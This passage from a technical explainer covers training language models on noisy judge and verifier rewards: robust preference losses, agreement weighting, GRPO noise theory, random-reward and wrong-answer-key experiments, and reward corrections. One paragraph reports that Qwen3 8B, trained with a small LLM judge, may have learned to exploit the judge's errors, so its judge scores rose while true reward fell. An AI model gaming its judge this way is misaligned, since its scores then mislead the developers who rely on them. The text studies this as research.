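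These steps remove unreadable answers but not clear answers that are unreliable. To limit the remaining noise, Klissarov and colleagues set rewards below a threshold to zero. They also divided each reward by a power of how many times its message had already appeared in the game, so the agent could not benefit from repeating one event. Agents trained on this reward alone achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. Half labels clearly did not prevent learning there, but the conditions were easier than in RL-SaLLM-F. The judge itself chose "neither", and the messages came from players at many stages of training, so the data included many clear successes and failures.

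### Averaging the two orders

A developer who can read the judge's token probabilities can turn them into a soft label instead of assigning a half label or no label. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the judge first writes an assessment of two responses. The researchers then read the probabilities it gives to "1" and "2" as the preferred response, repeat the procedure with the responses in reverse order, and average the results into a soft label for the reward model.

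For example, a judge might give response A a probability of 0.90 when A comes first and 0.31 when it comes second. The order check would discard this pair because the preferred response changes. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.605, which still favours A. If the order shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both directions, the average always favours the response the judge would prefer without the bias. Averaging can therefore recover a preference that is weaker than the effect of the order. The probabilities still depend on the explanation the judge happened to write, so averaging the two orders does not remove all the randomness.

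The judges were Google's PaLM 2 models, and the smaller ones were especially prone to position bias. Even so, people preferred summaries from a policy trained with the smallest judge to those of the starting model in 68% of comparisons, compared with 71% for the largest judge and 73% for human labels. These win rates reflect the whole training procedure, so they don't show how much averaging the judgments from both orders helped.

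The same paper applies this idea to scores. The judge gives a probability to every score from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the scores weighted by those probabilities. This removes the randomness of drawing a single score and requires no extra calls. With the smallest judge, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the reward-model method 60% of the time. The direct method also avoids a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy changes, which could equally explain the improvement.

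### Losses that assume an error rate

If the developer has only one label per pair, there is no disagreement to measure. But the developer may know roughly what share of the labels is wrong, and can build that share, ε, into the loss. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and uses the policy's own probabilities as scores:

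score of a response = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may move away from it. For a pair in which the label prefers a to b, the loss is the same as for a reward model:

L(a over b) = −log sigmoid(score a − score b)

One way to allow for wrong labels is to mix in the opposite label:

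smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × L(a over b) + ε × L(b over a)

Label smoothing gives every pair the soft label 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, the loss for a single pair is lowest at a score gap of 1.39, so the policy can't become extremely confident about any one label. But smoothing doesn't correct the errors. If a is always better and 20% of the labels are wrong, a still wins in 80% of the labels, and the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39. Smoothing lowers a's average label to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which reduces the best gap to 0.75.

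Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss instead:

unbiased loss = [(1 − ε) × L(a over b) − ε × L(b over a)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, the loss for the given label has weight 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and the loss for the reversed label has weight −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. Suppose the correct label prefers a to b, and the policy scores response a one point higher than response b, so that L(a over b) is 0.313 and L(b over a) is 1.313. A correct label then gives a loss of 1.33 × 0.313 − 0.33 × 1.313 = −0.020, and a wrong one gives 1.33 × 1.313 − 0.33 × 0.313 = 1.647. The average over eight correct labels and two wrong ones is 0.313, the same as the unweighted loss when all the labels are correct.

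The gradient on the score gap shows how the three losses differ in training. Positive numbers widen the gap in favour of a.

| Loss, with ε = 0.2 and a gap of 1 | Correct label | Wrong label | Average over 8 correct and 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +0.27 | −0.73 | +0.07 |
| Smoothed | +0.07 | −0.53 | −0.05 |
| Unbiased | +0.60 | −1.06 | +0.27 |

Correct labels alone would give +0.27 under the plain loss, and the unbiased loss restores this on average. It does so by reacting more strongly to every label, including the wrong ones, which makes each update noisier. The variance of the loss is

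ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)² × [L(a over b) − L(b over a)]²

and the fraction in front grows quickly as ε approaches one half.

| Error rate ε | Weights in the unbiased loss | ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)² | Labels needed relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 and −0.13 | 0.14 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 0.44 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.75 and −0.75 | 1.31 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 3 and −2 | 6 | 25 times |
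| 0.45 | 5.5 and −4.5 | 24.75 | 100 times |

The last column is 1/(2p − 1)² with p = 1 − ε, the same multiple as for learning from noisy pass-or-fail labels. Chowdhury and colleagues derive it for their loss from an upper bound on the error. They note that dropping the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance of the loss bounded. Dropping it doesn't make learning easier, because it shrinks the useful part of the gradient by the same factor as the noise.

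The unbiased loss can also fall without limit if the network can memorise individual pairs. Its gradient on a pair equals the plain one plus ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 at ε = 0.2. This extra term never fades, so the network keeps widening the gap on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. If the developer overestimates ε, even the average loss has no lowest point. For example, if 10% of the labels are wrong and the developer assumes 20%, the average weights are 1.17 on the correct label and −0.17 on the opposite one. Underestimating ε only leaves part of the bias in place, so a low guess is safer than a high one.

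### Tests of the corrected losses

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested these losses by training GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the 10,000 training preferences reversed. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the unbiased loss, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with the smoothed loss. DPO on correct labels also reached 0.99. When they instead used the losses to train a reward model, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, the unbiased loss again did best at 0.94, but smoothing now helped, raising the reward from 0.78 to 0.87. The benefit of smoothing therefore seems to depend on whether the preferences train the policy directly or through a reward model.

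These conditions suited the unbiased loss, since the errors were random and the researchers knew their rate. Training was also short. Each pair appeared less than twice on average, so the model had little opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

The second test used dialogues from Anthropic with real human labels, whose error rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε with the unbiased loss and found that 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, they report a 51.2% improvement in win rate over the starting model for the unbiased loss, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for the smoothed loss. The comparison somewhat favours the unbiased loss, because they chose ε for it and then used the same value for smoothing.

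Chowdhury and colleagues call ε the flip rate. For an LLM judge, ε has to include persistent errors. Repeated calls don't reveal these errors, so measuring ε requires a sample of pairs with trusted labels. The correction also assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. If the judge mislabels mainly the pairs in which the worse answer is longer, no single value of ε will remove the preference for length.

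### Using a model's consistency to set the smoothing

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between two versions of a model to decide how much to smooth the preference labels. It studies self-rewarding models, which write several responses, rank them, and train on the best and worst as a preference pair. After each round of training, the new model ranks the next set of responses, so ranking mistakes can build up.

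In CREAM, the current model and the one from the previous round both rank five responses to each prompt. Wang and colleagues compare the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered differently. Five responses form ten pairs, so if the models agree on eight of them, tau is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They convert this to a consistency rate C = (tau + 1)/2, which is 0.8 here, and average it over all prompts. Training then minimises

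C × L(best over worst) + (1 − C) × L(worst over best)

This is the smoothed loss with ε = 1 − C. Because C is an average, all pairs in a round get the same smoothing, whether or not the two models agreed on them.

Wang and colleagues ran two rounds of self-rewarding on two models with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the models' average accuracy on five sets of questions in science, social reasoning and mathematics.

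| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Self-rewarding with plain labels | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Smoothing with a hand-tuned constant | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| CREAM | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| Labels from an external reward model and answer keys | 82.1% | 59.4% |

Plain self-rewarding lowered Llama-2's score by nine percentage points. Smoothing prevented this drop, but a constant worked almost as well as the measured consistency rate, and neither version improved much on the starting model. Measuring consistency made more difference for Llama-3. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the previous version of the model with an external reward model as the source of the second ranking. After one round, this raised the average of Llama-2, the weaker model, from 48.8% to 50.2% and made almost no difference for Llama-3.

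By the second round, the two versions of Llama-3 agreed on 92% of pairs, yet CREAM's ranking accuracy was at most about 70%. Two successive versions of a model share most of their mistakes, so C overstates how often the labels are right. CREAM ranks responses by how much training has raised their probability, because these small models did worse when prompted to act as judges, so it also doesn't measure the random error of a judge that writes its verdicts.

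### Weighting pairs by the agreement of reliable annotators

When several people label each pair, a developer can set a separate weight for every pair. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, call their version of this RGPO, for reliability-guided preference optimization. They estimate each annotator's reliability with Dawid and Skene's procedure, extended to allow ties, and drop every pair whose most likely true label is a tie. For the remaining pairs, they compute P, the reliability-weighted share of votes for one response, and leave out votes for a tie. The weight then depends on the entropy H, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split:

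H = −P × log₂ P − (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ × (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

The constant λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement, and the weight multiplies the DPO loss for the pair. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. The weight never falls below 0.5, so the formula only moderately reduces the influence of a contested pair. Unlike a soft label, it leaves the target unchanged, so training still pushes the pair's winner ever further ahead, but more slowly.

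Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. They measured the model's win rate against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, correcting for response length on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
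| RGPO reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from estimating the true labels, which also removes far more pairs because RGPO classified 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when all annotators counted equally. The weights helped only when combined with these cleaner labels. Using 1 − H itself as the weight, which gives almost no weight to a pair on which annotators split 3–2, brought the AlpacaEval result back to 35.5%. Results also varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B gained about one point on AlpacaEval 2 and lost about one on Arena-Hard.

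RGPO was built to exploit differences in reliability between people. Repeated calls to one LLM judge with the same prompt all have the same expected error rates, so any differences in their estimated reliability are due to chance. If these estimates are equal, P is the share of calls in which the judge prefers one response, and RGPO provides no more information than an ordinary soft label.

The calls' errors would also have to be independent given the true preference. If they are, and each call is right 80% of the time, all five calls are wrong on only 0.03% of pairs, and most wrong majorities are 3–2 votes, which get the lowest weight. But if the judge is always right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, every vote is unanimous, and RGPO keeps all the wrong labels at the full weight of 0.88.

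*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback as the reverse. This is oversimplified, since LLM judges can be very noisy on close pairs, but bias in AI feedback is the main obstacle to using RGPO this way. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models an AI judge's reward as the true reward plus a bias that depends on the input, such as a preference for long answers. This bias produces agreement between judgments, which RGPO would treat as a sign of reliability.

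Several different models would be closer to the annotators RGPO assumes, as long as they don't share too many mistakes. A developer could also treat different prompts or answer orders as separate annotators. Huang and colleagues did something similar with HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators. They treated each position in the list of ratings as one annotator, and RGPO still improved most results. With an LLM judge, this method could detect that one prompt is less reliable than the others, but not a mistake the judge makes under every prompt.

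## How much random error a learner can survive

A developer can also train on a noisy judge's verdicts without correcting them, using one verdict per response and counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If the errors are random, the policy often still improves, at a speed that depends mainly on J, which is one minus the sum of the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. But several well-known experiments make learners look more tolerant of random error than they are, partly because some of the improvement they measure would happen without a judge.

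### Why the signal shrinks by J

A wrong response passes with probability FP and a right one with probability 1 − FN, where FP and FN are the judge's two error rates. If the true reward is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

expected observed reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true reward

The expression in brackets is J. If the LLM judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones judged the four summaries of the bridge story with the same error rates, the faithful summaries, A and D, would get an average reward of 0.838, while B and C would get 0.336. GRPO subtracts the group mean of 0.587, which leaves +0.251 for the faithful summaries and −0.251 for the others. A perfect judge would give +0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting the mean removes the constant FP, which raises every reward equally, and leaves the correct signal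 multiplied by J, here 0.502.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that in a large group, the gap between the average advantage of right and wrong responses is

gap = J / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of responses the judge passes. The table compares the same judge with a perfect one.

| Responses that are right | Gap, perfect judge | Gap, noisy judge | Signal kept |
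|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.50 | 1.01 | 40% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.29 | 28% |

The noisy judge does the most damage when the policy is nearly perfect. At that point, a perfect judge would fail only 5% of responses, so the standard deviation of its scores is small and each wrong response gets a heavy penalty. The noisy judge fails 19% of responses, most of them correct, so the penalty for a wrong response is much weaker.

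### Slower learning, no learning or collapse

Rad and colleagues use this gap to predict a whole training run. Let w be the share of wrong responses to a prompt and η the learning rate. In the simplest version of their model,

rate of change of w = −η × J / √(q(1 − q)) × w²(1 − w)²

Every other factor is positive unless the policy is always wrong, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above 0, wrong responses become rarer until none are left. If J is 0, nothing changes on average, and if J is below 0, wrong responses become more common until no right ones are left. Noise that leaves J positive therefore changes how long learning takes but not its final result, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". When the policy is always wrong, the last factor is zero because training can't reward a right answer that never appears.

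They estimate that a judge with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect judge, but their equation gives a larger slowdown. If the judge makes each kind of error 25% of the time, going from 50% right to 90% right takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect judge, and reaching 99% takes 4.9 times as long. The share of wrong responses eventually falls as the inverse square of training time with a perfect judge, but only as the inverse of training time if the judge rejects some right responses.

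The claim that final accuracy stays the same also assumes unlimited training and no constraint on the policy. Developers often add a KL penalty (for Kullback-Leibler, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ), which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the model it started from. Training then stops where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker signal puts that point closer to the starting model. Suppose a policy starts with half its responses right, and a perfect judge brings it to 90% under the penalty. With the same penalty, a judge with J = 0.5 brings it to only about 78%, however long training continues. The penalty helps when J is negative, because it prevents total collapse.

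Gupta and Joshi describe a test under these less favourable conditions, with a fixed amount of training, a KL penalty and no limit on the size of each update. Random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending largely on the model. Restoring the usual limit on update size recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the set-up caused part of the drop.

### A test of the threshold at zero

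Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems with noise added to the feedback. A program ran each solution against unit tests, then reversed the result at chosen rates, independently for each response. They used GRPO with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty, and repeated each condition five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

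| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The policy improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and collapsed when it was −0.1, much faster than expected for that value. Rad and colleagues note that their software gave a reward of zero to responses that exceeded the length limit, which added false negatives and may have lowered the true J.

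Training lasted only 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have reached 20.8%. Within those steps, noise clearly lowered the result. Even at J = 0.7, the policy gained 5.8 points instead of 8.0.

The two conditions with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result on late training, but that result implies the opposite, since it predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives. Their formula for the gap between right and wrong responses explains the finding better. When only 12.8% of responses are right, the judge that makes only false negatives passes about 4% of them, so the standard deviation is small and the gap is 1.56. The judge that makes only false positives passes 74%, and the gap is 0.68. In groups of eight, the first judge's advantage is smaller, about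 25%, because it often fails the whole group, which produces no update. According to the formula, the order reverses once the policy gets more than half its responses right. It is therefore reasonable to treat random false positives as worse than random false negatives on hard tasks, but this may not hold on easy ones.

### Reversing whole questions or single responses

The most widely cited evidence of tolerance comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of questions, so that every right response to those questions got 0 and every wrong one got 1. The model started at about 5% on the benchmark MATH-500. Its best score was 75.85% with correct rewards and 72.02% with 40% of questions reversed (a J of only 0.2). Training failed when they reversed 50%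 of questions.

Averaging explains much of this. In a batch of 128 questions, on average 51 would push the policy the wrong way and 77 the right way. The reversed questions would outnumber the others in fewer than one batch in a hundred, so nearly every update still points in roughly the right direction, but with a fifth of the normal strength.

Other models did worse with noisy rewards. Lv and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B learned less even from correct rewards and tolerated noise poorly. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at 30% reversals, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. One possible reason is that Lv and colleagues used PPO, which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of the group average. Suppose the policy never solves a certain question and the developer reverses the rewards on 30% of questions. The network learns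 to predict a reward of 0.3, so the wrong responses all get −0.3 if the question's rewards are correct and +0.7 if they are reversed. These values average to zero over many questions, but a policy that solves few problems receives mostly this kind of noise.

Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they expected separate reversals for each response to have little effect on the final result, but the evidence for GRPO suggests the opposite. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained two models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, rewarding each program by the share of tests it passed. They reversed 10% of the results in four ways and measured the best reward on 90 validation problems, using the correct tests.

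| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while errors in single responses lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most noisy conditions had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but the pattern was the same for both models.

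The algebra of GRPO explains this. If an error reverses every reward in a group, each advantage changes sign but keeps its size. Reversing a fraction f of groups therefore multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2f. If all eight responses to a problem are correct, reversing their rewards leaves them equal, so the error has no effect. If the judge instead errs on each response independently, at a rate of 10%, it will mark at least one of eight correct responses as wrong 57% of the time. When it marks exactly one as wrong, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 despite being correct. Such groups become common as the policy improves.

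This matters for LLM judges because the random error seen when a judge is called repeatedly is mostly the more harmful kind, which varies from response to response. A judge may misread a question and misjudge every response to it, but token sampling affects each response differently. Experiments that reverse the feedback on every response to a question therefore probably overstate how much of this error a GRPO policy can tolerate.

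Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group reversals at more rates. Averaged over two late checkpoints, Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of the clean result up to a rate of 20% and lost 2.0 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40%, the rate at which Lv and colleagues had seen only a small loss. Plesner and colleagues also tried rates of 5% and 30% on graduate-level science questions, where the noisy runs finished within half a point of the clean one. But clean training gained only six points on those questions, and each condition was run only once.

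Comparing each loss with the improvement that correct rewards produced gives a different picture from the raw scores.

| Study | Injected errors | J | Gain with correct rewards | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 71 points | 5% |
| Plesner and colleagues | 30% of groups | 0.4 | 40 points | 5% |
| Rad and colleagues | single responses | 0.7 | 8 points | 28% |

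Rad and colleagues had the best J but lost the largest share of the gain. Their errors affected single responses, which fits the finding about GRPO, but the studies also differed in their tasks and amounts of training. The total gain, from 5% to 76% in 150 steps, is also unlikely to come entirely from better mathematics.

### Gains that need little or no judging

Another experiment by Lv and colleagues helps explain the 71-point gain. They stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for using 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". The model's score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then fell because its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer.

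They conclude that training mainly brings out reasoning the model learned earlier, so even a wrong answer can contain reasoning worth rewarding. That is plausible, but it weakens their evidence of noise tolerance. If the model reaches 70.21% without any checking, then checking adds only the last 5.6 points of the clean result. Noise at 40% lowered the score by 3.8 points, about two thirds of that gain. These are peak scores from single experiments, so the fraction is rough, but a benchmark score may barely fall even when noise removes most of what the judge contributed.

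Another part of the gain comes from learning the answer format, which a very noisy reward can teach. A policy that doesn't put its final answer in the required box gets no credit, even if its mathematics is right. Plesner and colleagues can't fully separate better formatting from better programming either, because their penalty for leaving out a code block stayed correct in every noisy condition.

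Even more surprisingly, a team led by Rulin Shao improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by training it with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards make J zero, so the theory predicts no improvement. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

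Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. The first, from Shao's team, is that the limit on each update favours what the model already tends to do. The limit is proportional to a token's current probability, so if the limit is 20%, a token at 10% can reach only 12% in one update, while one at 90% can reach 100%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit stops the upward pushes on rare tokens sooner. The policy therefore drifts towards its common choices, which for this model include reasoning in the style of computer code, and that happens to work well on mathematics.

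The second explanation is that the model saw the test problems during earlier training (contamination). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for this model, but it doesn't show how random rewards would lead the model to produce memorised answers.

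Supporters of the third explanation emphasise the model's strength. They calculate that the bias from the update limit is too small to matter, and report that random rewards improved models other than Qwen. The studies differ in their prompts, update limits and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

Random rewards don't help every Qwen model. Rad and colleagues found a gain of only 0.6 points on programming, and training failed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for half the questions. To find out whether a noisy judge is useful, a developer should therefore also train one policy with random rewards and another with rewards for format alone. If these policies score as well as the one trained with the judge, the judge's verdicts added no benefit that the benchmark can detect.

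### Wrong labels that match the policy's own mistakes

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that earlier work underestimated the damage from noise because some of its noisy data were correct. "Verifiable rewards" are rewards from an automatic check, such as a comparison with an answer key. Shao's team had also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an answer key made entirely of the model's own answers that had been marked wrong, and reported accuracy on MATH-500 within 5% of clean training. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these answers and found that eight were right. They had been marked wrong because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

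They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with that list and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. The same model, trained on this key with GRPO, scored 9.0 points lower than with clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another set of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. When allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training.

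With a wrong answer key, unlike a random reversal, the same wrong answer earns the reward every time. The right answer always fails, so for that question FN is 1 and J equals −m, where m is the chance that a wrong response matches the key. When the key comes from the model's own mistakes, m is fairly high from the start, and rewarding the mistake raises it further. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The policy earned average rewards 149% higher on the wrong key than on the correct one, and its responses became less varied.

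They also tried an answer key of random numbers, which the policy would rarely match. J should then be close to zero, yet accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, possibly because an accidental match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, which strongly reinforces whatever the policy wrote. The theory describes average behaviour in large groups and doesn't capture such rare, large updates.

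Real human errors had similar effects. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that had mistakes. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. The models ranged from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, so size alone does not protect a model from bad labels. An algorithm designed to correct for known error rates did not reliably recover the lost points.

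### How far the type of noise explains the disagreement

At low error rates, the two papers' results are closer than the words "good enough" and "destructive" in their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang measured an average loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels, and Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of about 0.6 points with 10% of groups reversed. These results come from different tasks, and neither shows a collapse.

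A rate of 50% also means different things in the two kinds of experiment. If a share x of questions has a wrong key, right responses fail on that share, and wrong responses pass on it only when they match the key. Over the whole training set,

J = 1 − x − x × m

If m is 0.2, J is 0.4 when half the answers in the key are wrong and 0 when half the rewards are reversed. A policy can therefore still learn in the first case but not in the second. The policies Zhu and Kang trained on 50% wrong labels did not collapse, though they finished at least three points below clean training on MATH-500.

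But J averaged over all questions doesn't capture the harm from errors in the answer key. Random errors largely cancel as training continues, whereas a faulty key keeps J at 1 on some questions and below 0 on others. More training then strengthens both the right answers and the wrong ones, and may spread the reasoning behind the wrong ones to new questions.

Zhu and Kang criticise Lv and colleagues on this point because a rule-based checker repeats the same mistakes rather than reversing rewards at random. The criticism is fair for answer keys, but an LLM judge with sampling on makes both repeated and random errors. If its usual verdict is always right and its flip rate is 13.6%, the average that Yagubyan measured, J is 0.73 and the policy should still learn, but more slowly. If some of its usual verdicts are wrong, those errors behave more like errors in an answer key.

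Fewer experiments have tested errors that a model makes by itself, and their results are mixed. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with an LLM judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best reward of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. The decline with the smaller judge may mean that Qwen3 8B had learned to exploit the judge's errors, but each judge was used in only one run.

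Lv and colleagues trained three reward models on human ratings of open-ended answers, stopping when the models reached 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy. They used each reward model to train a policy, and GPT-4o compared the policies on 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of questions, too few to show a real difference, but it clearly beat the one trained with the 65% model. A smaller policy, Qwen2.5-3B, collapsed when trained with such reward models without correction.

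Gupta and Joshi cite a stricter result for judges that compare responses with a reference answer. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If an 81% accurate judge made both kinds of error equally often and at random, its J would be 0.62, and the policy should have improved.

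## Correcting the policy update for a noisy judge

Random errors in a judge's yes-or-no verdicts reduce the policy's learning signal, on average, to a fraction J of its original size. A developer who knows the judge's two error rates can correct for this with simple algebra, and several recent methods apply this correction in reinforcement learning. In GRPO, however, the usual normalisation cancels the correction. The methods therefore change the normalisation too, which makes it hard to tell which change produces their gains.

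### Two ways to correct a verdict

The *backward correction* replaces each observed reward, 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, with

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

Suppose the false-positive rate FP is 0.2 and the false-negative rate FN is 0.1, so the denominator, J, is 0.7. A pass becomes (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.143 and a fail becomes −0.2/0.7 = −0.286. A right response passes 90% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1. A wrong response passes 20% of the time and averages 0, so both averages match the rewards a perfect judge would give. The unbiased preference loss uses the same algebra and has the same weakness. A single mistaken verdict still pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and by more than it would without the correction.

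*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) derives this correction for policy training and adds a *forward correction* that needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the update for each response by FN if the response passes and by FN − 1 if it fails. In the example, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9. A right response gets an average weight of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and a wrong one gets 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7. On average, the update acts only on wrong responses, making them less likely and so raising the probability of right ones. The false-positive rate affects only the size of this average update, and the developer can compensate by adjusting the learning rate.

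The forward correction's weights are the observed rewards minus 0.9. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the average update, because pushing all possible responses down equally leaves their probabilities unchanged. Training on the raw verdicts therefore also moves the policy in the right direction on average. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, but argue that the subtracted constant still matters in real training, where batches are small and the algorithm limits the size of each update.

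Similarly, once the algorithm has subtracted the group's mean, the backward correction only divides the rewards by J. If a judge has the same pair of error rates for everything it grades, neither correction changes how responses rank by reward, and both can only change how strongly the policy responds to each group of verdicts.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

In ordinary GRPO, even the change in strength disappears. Suppose three of four responses pass. The raw rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of +0.58 for each pass and −1.73 for the fail. The backward correction turns the rewards into 1.14, 1.14, 1.14 and −0.29. This scales their differences and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. The forward weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9 also give these advantages.

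Cai and colleagues avoid this by skipping the group normalisation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group and divide by a constant, or by a scale that changes slowly during training. For the forward correction, they subtract nothing and use the weights directly as advantages. If all four responses in a group fail, each then gets an advantage of −0.9, whereas under GRPO each would get zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

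*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) keeps the group mean and changes the divisor. It applies the backward correction to two algorithms. The first is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the correction reduces to a division by J. This has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point. With J = 0.59, for example, a developer could get the same effect without changing the rewards by multiplying the learning rate by 1.7 and the penalty's weight by 0.59.

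The second version corrects GRPO itself. It divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect judge's rewards would have had:

estimated variance = variance of corrected rewards − [m × FN(1 − FN) + (1 − m) × FP(1 − FP)] / J²

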